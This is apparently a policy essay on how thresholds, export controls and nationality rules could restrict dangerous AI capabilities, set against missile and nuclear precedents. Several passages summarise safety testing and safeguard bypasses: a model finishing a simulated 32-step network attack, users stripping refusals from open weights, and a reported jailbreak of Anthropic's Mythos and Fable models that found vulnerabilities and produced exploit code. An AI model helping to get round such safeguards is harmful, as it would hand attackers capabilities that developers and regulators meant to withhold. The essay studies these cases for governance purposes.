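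AI companies can change the situation faster than diplomats can respond. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Today, July 2026), Shaw, Herzog and Potter warn that a laboratory's decision about whether and how to release a model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. They call on governments, AI firms and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices become constraints. A universal ban has a stricter deadline than most rules because the release of a single dangerous open-weight model would undo it.

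## Technical thresholds that trigger a restriction

A technical threshold is a performance level above which a restriction applies and below which nobody needs permission. The draft superintelligence treaty uses thresholds to hold back every developer at once, but most thresholds are meant only to pick out the few items dangerous enough to refuse, while leaving the rest of trade and research alone. How well a threshold does this depends on how closely the quantity officials measure tracks the harm they fear.

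### The missile line

Missile suppliers have used a threshold of range and payload since 1987, when the United States and six other countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Its 35 current members voluntarily apply common export guidelines through their own laws. The most sensitive class, Category I, includes complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The guidelines set a "strong presumption to deny" these exports, whatever the buyer wants them for. A government may make exceptions only rarely and with binding assurances from the buyer's government, and it may not export factories for making them at all.

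Half a tonne is roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 km is far enough to matter in a regional war. Engineers can work out both figures from a design or a test flight. Throwing half a tonne that distance also takes as much energy now as it did in 1987. The threshold fits other weapons less well because a biological payload could weigh far less. The regime partly makes up for this with a looser Category II, which covers any drone with a range of 300 km regardless of payload. The regime also has a presumption against exporting any missile that a government believes the buyer intends for weapons of mass destruction.

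Crewed aircraft are outside the regime, although many carry heavier loads much further. The line therefore reflects what suppliers were willing to give up as well as what they feared, and large drones later tested that willingness. From 2017 the United States asked its partners to relax the rules for slower drones, and in July 2020 it acted alone. *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy* (Ortagus, 2020) announced that Washington would use its "national discretion" to treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II. According to BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, this replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exporters. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* lists the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk among the drones affected.

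In September 2025 the State Department went further and began to review drone exports much like those of crewed fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change would open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones. An unnamed U.S. official told Reuters that the United States would otherwise cede the market to Turkey and China. Without the presumption of denial, the decision depended on the buyer. Washington had meanwhile kept large drones from Ukraine for fear that the technology would fall into enemy hands.

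The 500 kg and 300 km thresholds have not changed, but crossing them now has a milder consequence for an American drone. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that loosening the rules for drones could legitimise doing the same for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, welcomes that direction and calls for more radical reform, arguing that selling capable American missiles to chosen buyers improves security. The Congressional Research Service finds the effect on proliferation uncertain. It also lists China and the United Arab Emirates as reported exporters of Category I drones. Neither is an MTCR member, though China agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. When a buyer can turn to another supplier, an American refusal loses the manufacturer a sale and may do little to limit what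 the buyer can acquire.

The same reasoning recently led the United States to relax a limit on commercial drones. Until August 2026, it controlled many of them on national security grounds if they could fly for 30 minutes. According to Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs*, BIS raised the limit to three hours because comparable drones were available worldwide, but kept the missile controls at 300 km. It also kept strict controls on cheap drones that carry sensitive thermal cameras or navigation equipment, because a buyer could remove the part. Flight time was a poor measure because commercial drones kept improving beyond the limit. Most quantities that regulators measure for AI have the same weakness.

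### Counting what goes into a model

AI has no payload or range to measure, so regulators often measure inputs such as training compute. *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training compute. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

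The presumption puts a developer under supervision, and a developer who meets the resulting duties may sell the model to anyone the law otherwise allows. But supervision can end in exclusion from the market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

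The United States set a threshold ten times higher, with a harsher consequence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that limited chip exports by country and required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone could download anyway, and closed models weaker than the best open ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so the control had little chance to block any exports. The exemption for weaker closed models reflected the limits of what a licence can achieve, but each strong open release would have freed more closed models from control.

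The two levels illustrate how a threshold can depend on the harm a mistake does. If a harmless developer above the threshold only has to run tests and write reports, *D*, the harm from a false denial, is small, so the threshold can be low even though it catches more harmless developers. If officials refuse the export outright, *D* is larger and a higher threshold makes more sense.

Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when a restriction can still prevent the model from being built. The estimate needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and how long they will run. Compute also correlates with general performance, but less closely with any particular skill. A model trained mainly on genetic sequences can be useful to biologists with a fraction of the compute used to train a chatbot. President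 Biden's 2023 order on AI, which his successor revoked, therefore set a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mostly on biological sequence data and 10²⁶ FLOP for others.

Training compute also leaves out later gains in ability. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, giving it abilities that its own training compute would not have produced. Users can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer. Neither adds much to the training compute that the regulator counts.

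Chip thresholds apply one step earlier. In October 2022 the United States restricted chips that exceeded both a certain computing speed and a certain rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with a connection slow enough to stay below the limit. A year later the United States dropped the connection rate and set a threshold of 4,800 for total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An A100 scores about 5,000 and an H100 nearly 16,000. The new rule also measured performance per area of silicon, to stop buyers from getting round it with many smaller chips.

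Nvidia then designed the H20 chip for China. It scores about 2,400 but has enough memory to run trained models well. Engineers can design chips to stay under a published threshold, and a chip that is slow by one measure can still be good at a task that measure doesn't capture. The threshold also doesn't exclude anyone by itself, because whether a chip above it needs a licence depends on where the chip is being sent.

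### Testing what a model can do

An outcome threshold applies when tests indicate that a model has a dangerous capability, however little compute went into it. AI developers wrote most of the outcome thresholds now in use. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to people with basic training who want to make a known threat. It is Critical if it would let an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process without people. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for High models, and during development too for Critical ones.

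Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, draws a similar distinction for chemical and biological weapons. Its CB-1 threshold covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making known types of weapon. CB-2 covers help to skilled and reasonably well-funded teams in making new ones that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as Covid-19. Both companies thus make the distinction Bajema and Zarka draw between uplift for novices and raising the ceiling for experts.

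These levels track the danger more closely than a count of calculations does, but they can't be measured directly, because someone has to decide how much help is "meaningful". Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that AI companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but that judging when it creates a concrete security risk takes experts on weapons and conflict. They add that several developers recently restricted their systems because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. A developer who acts on that basis restricts a model before anyone has proved the capability. This lowers the rate of false admission but also restricts some models that would have made no difference.

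### An attack in 32 steps

The strongest public tests of cyber capability use a cyber range, a copy of a computer network that testers build for practice attacks. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one that imitates a company's network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 14 to 20 hours to complete it. The steps require different skills, and a model that fails at one usually cannot reach the next.

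In March 2026 AISI published results for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent. In April AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. According to Herzog and colleagues, Anthropic had already restricted public access to that model because it could discover and exploit unknown security flaws.

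Since performance was still rising with the token budget, a score on such a test is a lower bound on what a user with more money or patience could achieve. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.3, five attempts give a chance of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent, of at least one success. A restriction that applied only to models that succeed most of the time would miss this model, even though an attacker could use it by trying repeatedly.

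However, a real attacker would have trouble getting five uninterrupted attempts. AISI's range had no defenders watching it, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The result is good evidence that AI can take over a weakly defended company network on its own, but much weaker evidence that it could destroy a country's critical infrastructure. On AISI's seven-step range imitating an industrial control system, the best of the seven models completed fewer than two steps on average. Those models are no longer the strongest, so the low score is better evidence of what AI could do in early 2026 than of whether a model would cross such a threshold now.

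### A laboratory trial with novices

For biology, testers long relied on written questions, which a model can answer well without being much help at a laboratory bench. The research organisation Active Site ran a more realistic test between June and August 2025 and published it in February 2026. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models for a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble part of a virologist's work. The investigators who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

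Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, but that difference could have arisen by chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied a novice's success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

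This trial is the most direct evidence so far on thresholds such as CB-1, and it counts against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn an amateur into a virologist in a few weeks. But so few people completed the sequence that a trial of this size would usually miss even a doubling of the completion rate. It also involved no weapon and left out acquiring restricted materials, producing a pathogen in quantity and delivering it. It has no bearing on CB-2, which concerns experts, and developers have since replaced the models it tested several times.

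Researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio got a very different result the same month when they tested novices on biological problems at a computer. Novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those without, and on three of four benchmarks they beat experts who had only the internet. The two studies suggest that AI makes up for a lack of knowledge sooner than a lack of manual skill. A threshold based on written tests would therefore trigger earlier than one based on laboratory work, and a regulator who fears false admissions more than false denials would prefer it.

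Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) see testing as the bottleneck. Models improve faster than evaluations, and in biology, uncertain data and tacit laboratory skills make it hard to measure how much AI adds. Without a credible baseline, nobody can say how far a new model exceeds it. Trials with human participants also take months to run and report, and developers may release another generation of models in that time.

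### How an input threshold ages

Counting compute avoids these difficulties, but the same count buys more every year. If a capability takes *C* FLOP to train today and methods become *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years it takes

*C* ÷ *g*ᵗ.

Only a very large developer can afford a capability that now needs 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how this requirement falls at different rates. Its last column gives the training time on sixteen H100 chips running at full speed, the largest cluster that the draft superintelligence treaty would leave unmonitored.

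| Yearly gain *g* | Needed after two years | Needed after four years | Time on 16 H100s after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 19 years |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.4 years |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.7 × 10²² FLOP | 8 weeks |
| 10 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 1 week |

After four years at any of these rates, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover a newly trained model with the original capability. At *g* = 1.8, its developer would still need a data centre, which officials could find. At *g* = 6, a small company or a well-funded cult could train it, provided it also had the necessary data and engineers.

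Nobody knows *g* precisely. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language modelling performance had halved about every eight months, which makes *g* about 3. Their range of five to fourteen months gives values from 5.3 down to 1.8. Over four years, that uncertainty alone changes the answer by a factor of about 70. Researchers at MIT later found that much of the gain appears only in large training runs, so a group with a small cluster may benefit less than average.

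*Small models, big threats* (2026) points to a faster rate. It tracks how large a model had to be over time to beat each of several scores on a public leaderboard, and the size needed to score 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. Training compute grows with model size multiplied by the amount of training data, so compute would also have fallen tenfold if the amount of data had stayed the same. But developers often train small models on more data to compensate for their size, so compute probably fell by less. A smaller model still needs less equipment to run, which matters to someone who has obtained the weights and doesn't need to train a model.

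All these estimates come from general benchmarks. Models' efficiency at learning to help with a weapon could improve faster or more slowly than the estimates suggest, and researchers are reluctant to publish the measurements that would show which.

Falling training costs also complicate compute thresholds, because hardware gets cheaper while methods improve. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, describe an image classifier that reaches 93 percent accuracy on a standard test. Training one cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year. A compute threshold doesn't account for cheaper chips, which let more people afford any given amount of compute.

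Falling training costs also help the leading developers. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe an access effect, in which more actors can train a model of a given performance, and a performance effect, in which every actor, including the richest, can train a better model than before. A developer with a hundred times the compute of its rivals can use the gain to push further ahead, and will tend to find new capabilities first.

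Some super weapons, such as a better cyberweapon, work through advantage over a rival. For these, the performance effect may preserve the existing order because the defender's models improve too. But a pathogen is just as deadly when somebody else has a better model, so the access effect dominates unless the leaders use their head start to build defences such as vaccines or screening. A compute threshold can at best give them time to do this.

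### Open weights and the length of the delay

Most people who want a capability will wait for a model they can download rather than train one themselves, which shortens the delay considerably. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch study that found open-weight models 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. More recent estimates by Epoch and AISI range from about three to eight months.

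Suppose a closed model crosses an outcome threshold in January and its developer limits access. If open-weight developers keep to the recent pattern, anyone will be able to download a comparable model between April and September. That model's developer may have built in refusals, but Özcan and colleagues point out that users who hold the weights can remove them with little effort or expense, sometimes by accident while adapting the model to a harmless task. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, and licences have not helped much either. Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes that the licence forbade.

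Efficiency gains alone cannot explain so short a lag. At *g* = 3, the compute needed for a capability falls by only about half in eight months, so an open-weight developer who catches up in that time usually needs either resources of the same order as the leader's or use of the leader's outputs. The restricted capability spreads because a few well-funded companies choose to publish their weights. This is inconvenient for a regulator, but a few companies with large data centres are much easier to deal with than everyone who might train a model in four years.

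The value of a few months' delay depends on the weapon. A software company that learns of a flaw early can fix it in that time, although operators of critical infrastructure may be slow to install the fix. Developing, producing and distributing a vaccine normally takes longer than that. The general lag also may not describe dangerous capabilities well. Open-weight developers can leave material on pathogens out of the training data, and the model might then trail far behind on that subject alone. If none of them do this, the general lag is the safer assumption.

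### Keeping a threshold useful

Regulators can address the ageing problem by lowering the threshold as training methods improve. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* = 3 each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²³ after four years to keep catching the same capability. If the true factor were 6, that lower threshold would still be 16 times too high. Each cut also brings in more developers, including universities and small firms with no interest in weapons. This increases false denials, or at least the burden on harmless developers of proving that they are harmless. The draft superintelligence treaty avoids repeated cuts by banning research on more efficient training, which shows how extensive the restrictions must be for a fixed input threshold to remain effective.

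Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would soon exceed the EU's threshold, which is based on 2023 technology. Experts and governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Commission had not committed to doing so, although LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

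A single compute threshold cannot both limit supervision to the most advanced models and keep a particular weapon out of reach. It should rise as the frontier moves to serve the first aim, but fall as training needs less compute to serve the second. European law can treat its threshold as a guide to the frontier because the Commission can also designate smaller models, but officials then have to find out which ones deserve attention.

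An alternative to a compute threshold is to test for the dangerous capability directly, since a model that helps people make a pathogen is equally dangerous whether it took 10²⁶ FLOP or 10²³ to train. But if developers run the tests, those who want to avoid a restriction have little reason to be thorough. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and that Meta had released its most advanced open weights without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Tests also can't detect a dangerous capability until the developer has created it, when thieves may already want the model.

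A sensible compromise is to require testing for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and to base restrictions on the test results. A low compute threshold then does little harm, since the developer of a harmless model pays only for an evaluation. Small specialised models would still fall below the threshold, so regulators could set a separate one for those trained on biological data, as Biden's order did with its 1,000-fold lower figure, or require anyone who offers such a model for pathogen research to have it tested whatever its size.

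Releasing a model's weights needs a separate decision because it is irreversible. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness instead of a choice between fully open and fully closed models. A developer would open a model further only after credible evidence that the risks are manageable. The developer might first let people use the model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access, and publish the weights after outside testers have tried to misuse the model. A vaccine laboratory would get limited use of the model early and full control of it later, and defenders would have time to prepare in between.

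Staged release works best while the developer keeps the weights, because anyone who receives them can leak them. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online.

Holding back a model for a year also adds little safety if a rival, possibly under another government, publishes an equivalent after four months. When Özcan and colleagues compared national rules in mid-2025, the European Union's addressed open-weight models most fully, the United States had no enforceable framework for them, and China's dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. DeepSeek, whose open-weight releases were then close behind the best American models, is a Chinese company, so neither the European Union nor the United States could have made it wait.

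## Restricting by country and nationality

A government can control what its own companies give to foreigners, even if it cannot stop a foreign company from publishing a model. It usually does so with an identity rule, under which an official, or a company following the official's instructions, grants or refuses permission based on the applicant's nationality, location or ownership. The applicant's purpose makes no difference, so a vaccine researcher and a weapons designer from the same country get the same answer. If two researchers in the same laboratory hold different passports, one may be approved and the other refused.

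Governments like nationality rules because they are quick to apply. A clerk can check a passport in seconds, whereas an intelligence service may need months to find out what an applicant intends, and may still get it wrong. Applicants also have little to dispute, since nobody has accused them of anything. But these rules keep weapons from dangerous people only if nationality is a good guide to who is dangerous, and that varies by weapon.

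### The 1967 line in nuclear law

The best-known rule restricting a super weapon by country is in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Every other member has to join without nuclear weapons, promise never to acquire them and accept inspections. Many of those members call this unequal treatment discriminatory.

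The cutoff date makes it clear which states belong to the lawful group, because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide and nobody disputes who had tested a bomb by the end of 1966. It also prevents other states from gaining legal status by testing one later, as they could have if the treaty had recognised any state with the bomb. The treaty's other members cannot easily change the date, since each of the five lawful nuclear states can veto an amendment.

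The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, regardless of how responsibly it behaves. China qualified through a test in October 1964, although it initially rejected the treaty and, like France, did not join until 1992. India's first nuclear explosion was in 1974, seven years too late, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did before joining in 1991.

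India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not violate it by acquiring nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed having any. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, but the treaty recognises only the five that tested one before 1967. It treats the other four only as states that ought to disarm, so other governments have had to improvise ways of dealing with them. In 2008, after the United States vouched for India's record, the Nuclear Suppliers Group let its members sell civilian nuclear technology to India despite its arsenal, in effect judging India by its conduct instead of the treaty's cutoff date.

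A similar date for AI might license only those developers that had trained a model above some threshold by then. Like a fixed compute threshold, this rule would become outdated, whereas a bomb built in 1966 could still destroy a city. Inspectors would also find it harder to confirm who had qualified, because seismographs can detect a nuclear test but not a training run.

### Country lists

American export law sorts countries into groups, which exporters check to find out whether a shipment needs a licence. Group D has a separate list for each type of concern, including D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under an American arms embargo. China is in D:5, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists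 Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries there too. Group A:5 is for the most trusted partners, which can receive some sensitive goods without a licence for each shipment.

Officials can quickly move a country from one list to another. On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which made its government and approved companies eligible for licence-free shipments. Rep. Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected in a letter that the Commerce Department had given no evidence that the Emirates had stopped cooperating with China on AI (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They also asked whether political influence had played a role. A year earlier, the Congressional Research Service had listed the Emirates as a reported exporter of large military drones.

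The lists used to govern mainly where a chip went, so a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could rent them in a third country. In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule to close this gap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company from Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

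That limit equals about 750 H100s. Running at full speed, they could train a model at the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about five months. A Chinese vaccine laboratory could therefore still rent a good deal of computing power, and officials decide case by case above the limit. The rule's only distinction by purpose is an exclusion for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see.

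The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the United States sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Two data centres in the same Malaysian industrial park may therefore face different rules because one is owned from Kuala Lumpur and the other from California.

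### When showing counts as exporting

American law treats disclosing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export. Otherwise, a foreign engineer could get around a country list by learning the technology at an American company and taking that knowledge home. The export is deemed to go to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. American citizens and green card holders do not count as foreign persons, so a company needs no licence under this rule to share the technology with them.

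The history of nuclear weapons provides a good argument for restricting by country and nationality. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, took designs for uranium centrifuges back to Pakistan, where they helped produce the country's bomb. He later sold the technology to other countries. But such a rule would not have stopped Theodore Hall, a New York-born physicist at Los Alamos who passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

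The rule is harder to apply to AI models than to centrifuge drawings. An Anthropic engineer who handles model weights has the technology itself, whereas a customer only receives answers to questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating those answers as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch", because BIS has held that potential access to technology does not by itself reveal it. The best reply is that a rival can collect enough answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation. The essay responds that the disclosure rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

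### Ownership tests

The place where a company is registered may reveal little about who controls it, so regulators and developers look at its owners. BIS published one such ownership test, the Affiliates Rule, in September 2025. As Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains, the rule extends the restrictions on certain blacklisted parties to any foreign company in which they own 50 percent or more, directly or through other companies. Their shares are added together, so a company would fall under the rule if three blacklisted firms owned 20, 20 and 10 percent of it.

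The United States suspended the rule in November 2025 after a trade agreement with China, although the affiliates had not become any safer. The rule was due to return a year later, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed its return until 10 January 2027. An identity rule is easy to suspend and restore, which also makes it a convenient bargaining chip in trade talks.

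Anthropic introduced a similar test in September 2025 without waiting for the government. It already refused customers in certain countries, including China, and it now also refused any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered there, wherever the company operates. Anthropic explained that laws in those countries can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that some of these companies had been getting access through subsidiaries abroad.

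This test excludes different people than a passport check would. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore loses access even if it makes vaccines and all its staff are Singaporean, while a Chinese engineer at a German carmaker in Munich keeps access. The test is roughly right if the worry is that Beijing can give orders to the customer's owners, but it is irrelevant if the worry is what one employee might do.

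Fifty percent ownership is a convenient threshold but a rough measure of control. A shareholder with 40 percent may run a company if the other shares are widely held, while a pension fund with 60 percent may never interfere. Sellers also have to find out who the owners are. Under the November chip rule, BIS expects exporters to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers' ownership. If a data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping.

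### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block many cybersecurity tasks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce.

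Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order included deemed exports, so it covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

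Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in that time. A developer can usually estimate where a user is and ask a corporate customer who owns it, but neither reveals the user's citizenship. Many requests come from other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that a foreign employee might reach the model through an internal tool, a coding program or an automated agent that their employer had connected to it. Anthropic therefore shut down both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not mention.

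Even if Lutnick had barred only Chinese and Russian citizens, the result might have been the same, because Anthropic would still have had to identify them among what it called hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic could have obeyed an order based on location and corporate ownership much more easily at short notice, because it already enforced such restrictions.

### What the government feared

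News reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times, said he gave no basis for them. Reuters's report on the same letter, published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), described a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. The difference comes from the letter's two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies as a power to place interim controls on emerging technology and a regulation on unacceptable risks of diversion to military intelligence. Lutnick thus named a general danger but did not describe what the models could do for a foreign spy agency or what evidence had persuaded him.

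Outside the letter, one official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had bypassed the model's safeguards. The official added that the administration had asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked until the government's national security systems were stronger, perhaps within weeks. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

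Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5, not Mythos 5, found a few minor, known software flaws. The company objected that this was no reason to recall a product so many people used, and argued that no developer could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

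Anthropic later identified the source, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), as a report by Amazon researchers. They had got Fable 5 to find several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order did not stop Chinese intelligence from producing that demonstration, because it could already use a Chinese model to do so.

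Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in playing the finding down. The government may also have worried more about the next bypass than this one, since Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 and only the safeguards keep them from the public. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of those abilities. But that risk does not depend on nationality, because an American criminal could use such a jailbreak as easily as a Russian criminal could, and the order as written did not stop Americans from trying.

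Outside experts mostly sided with the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The members asked whether models that remained unrestricted had the same capability, and what criteria he would use to restore access.

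The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using the military intelligence regulation, which concerns specific countries, to require a licence for every foreigner. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

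Even so, the order took effect at once. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need approval from other departments (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that a phone call had prompted the decision and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks. He also thought the order was useful as a warning, because developers now knew the bureau could limit a model's spread if they ignored the voluntary testing programme that President Trump had set up on 2 June. Skipping approval by other departments made the order faster, but it also meant that nobody outside the Commerce Department had to check whether the measure fitted the danger.

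### The withdrawal and what stayed restricted

The government retreated in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for institutions named in an annex, along with "their foreign national employees", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counted more than 100 American institutions on the list, including large companies and government agencies. After two weeks, access depended on a person's employer instead of their nationality, so a French engineer at a listed American bank could use the model while an American at an unlisted one could not.

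On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. He wrote that "a license is no longer required" for either model, in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had committed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick did not define what would count as a reason to do so, or provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

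Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It admitted that the filter would block more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The final arrangement therefore moved some false denials from foreigners to programmers of every nationality.

| Period in 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 June | Licence required for all foreigners; Anthropic shuts it for everyone | Licence required for all foreigners; Anthropic shuts it for everyone |
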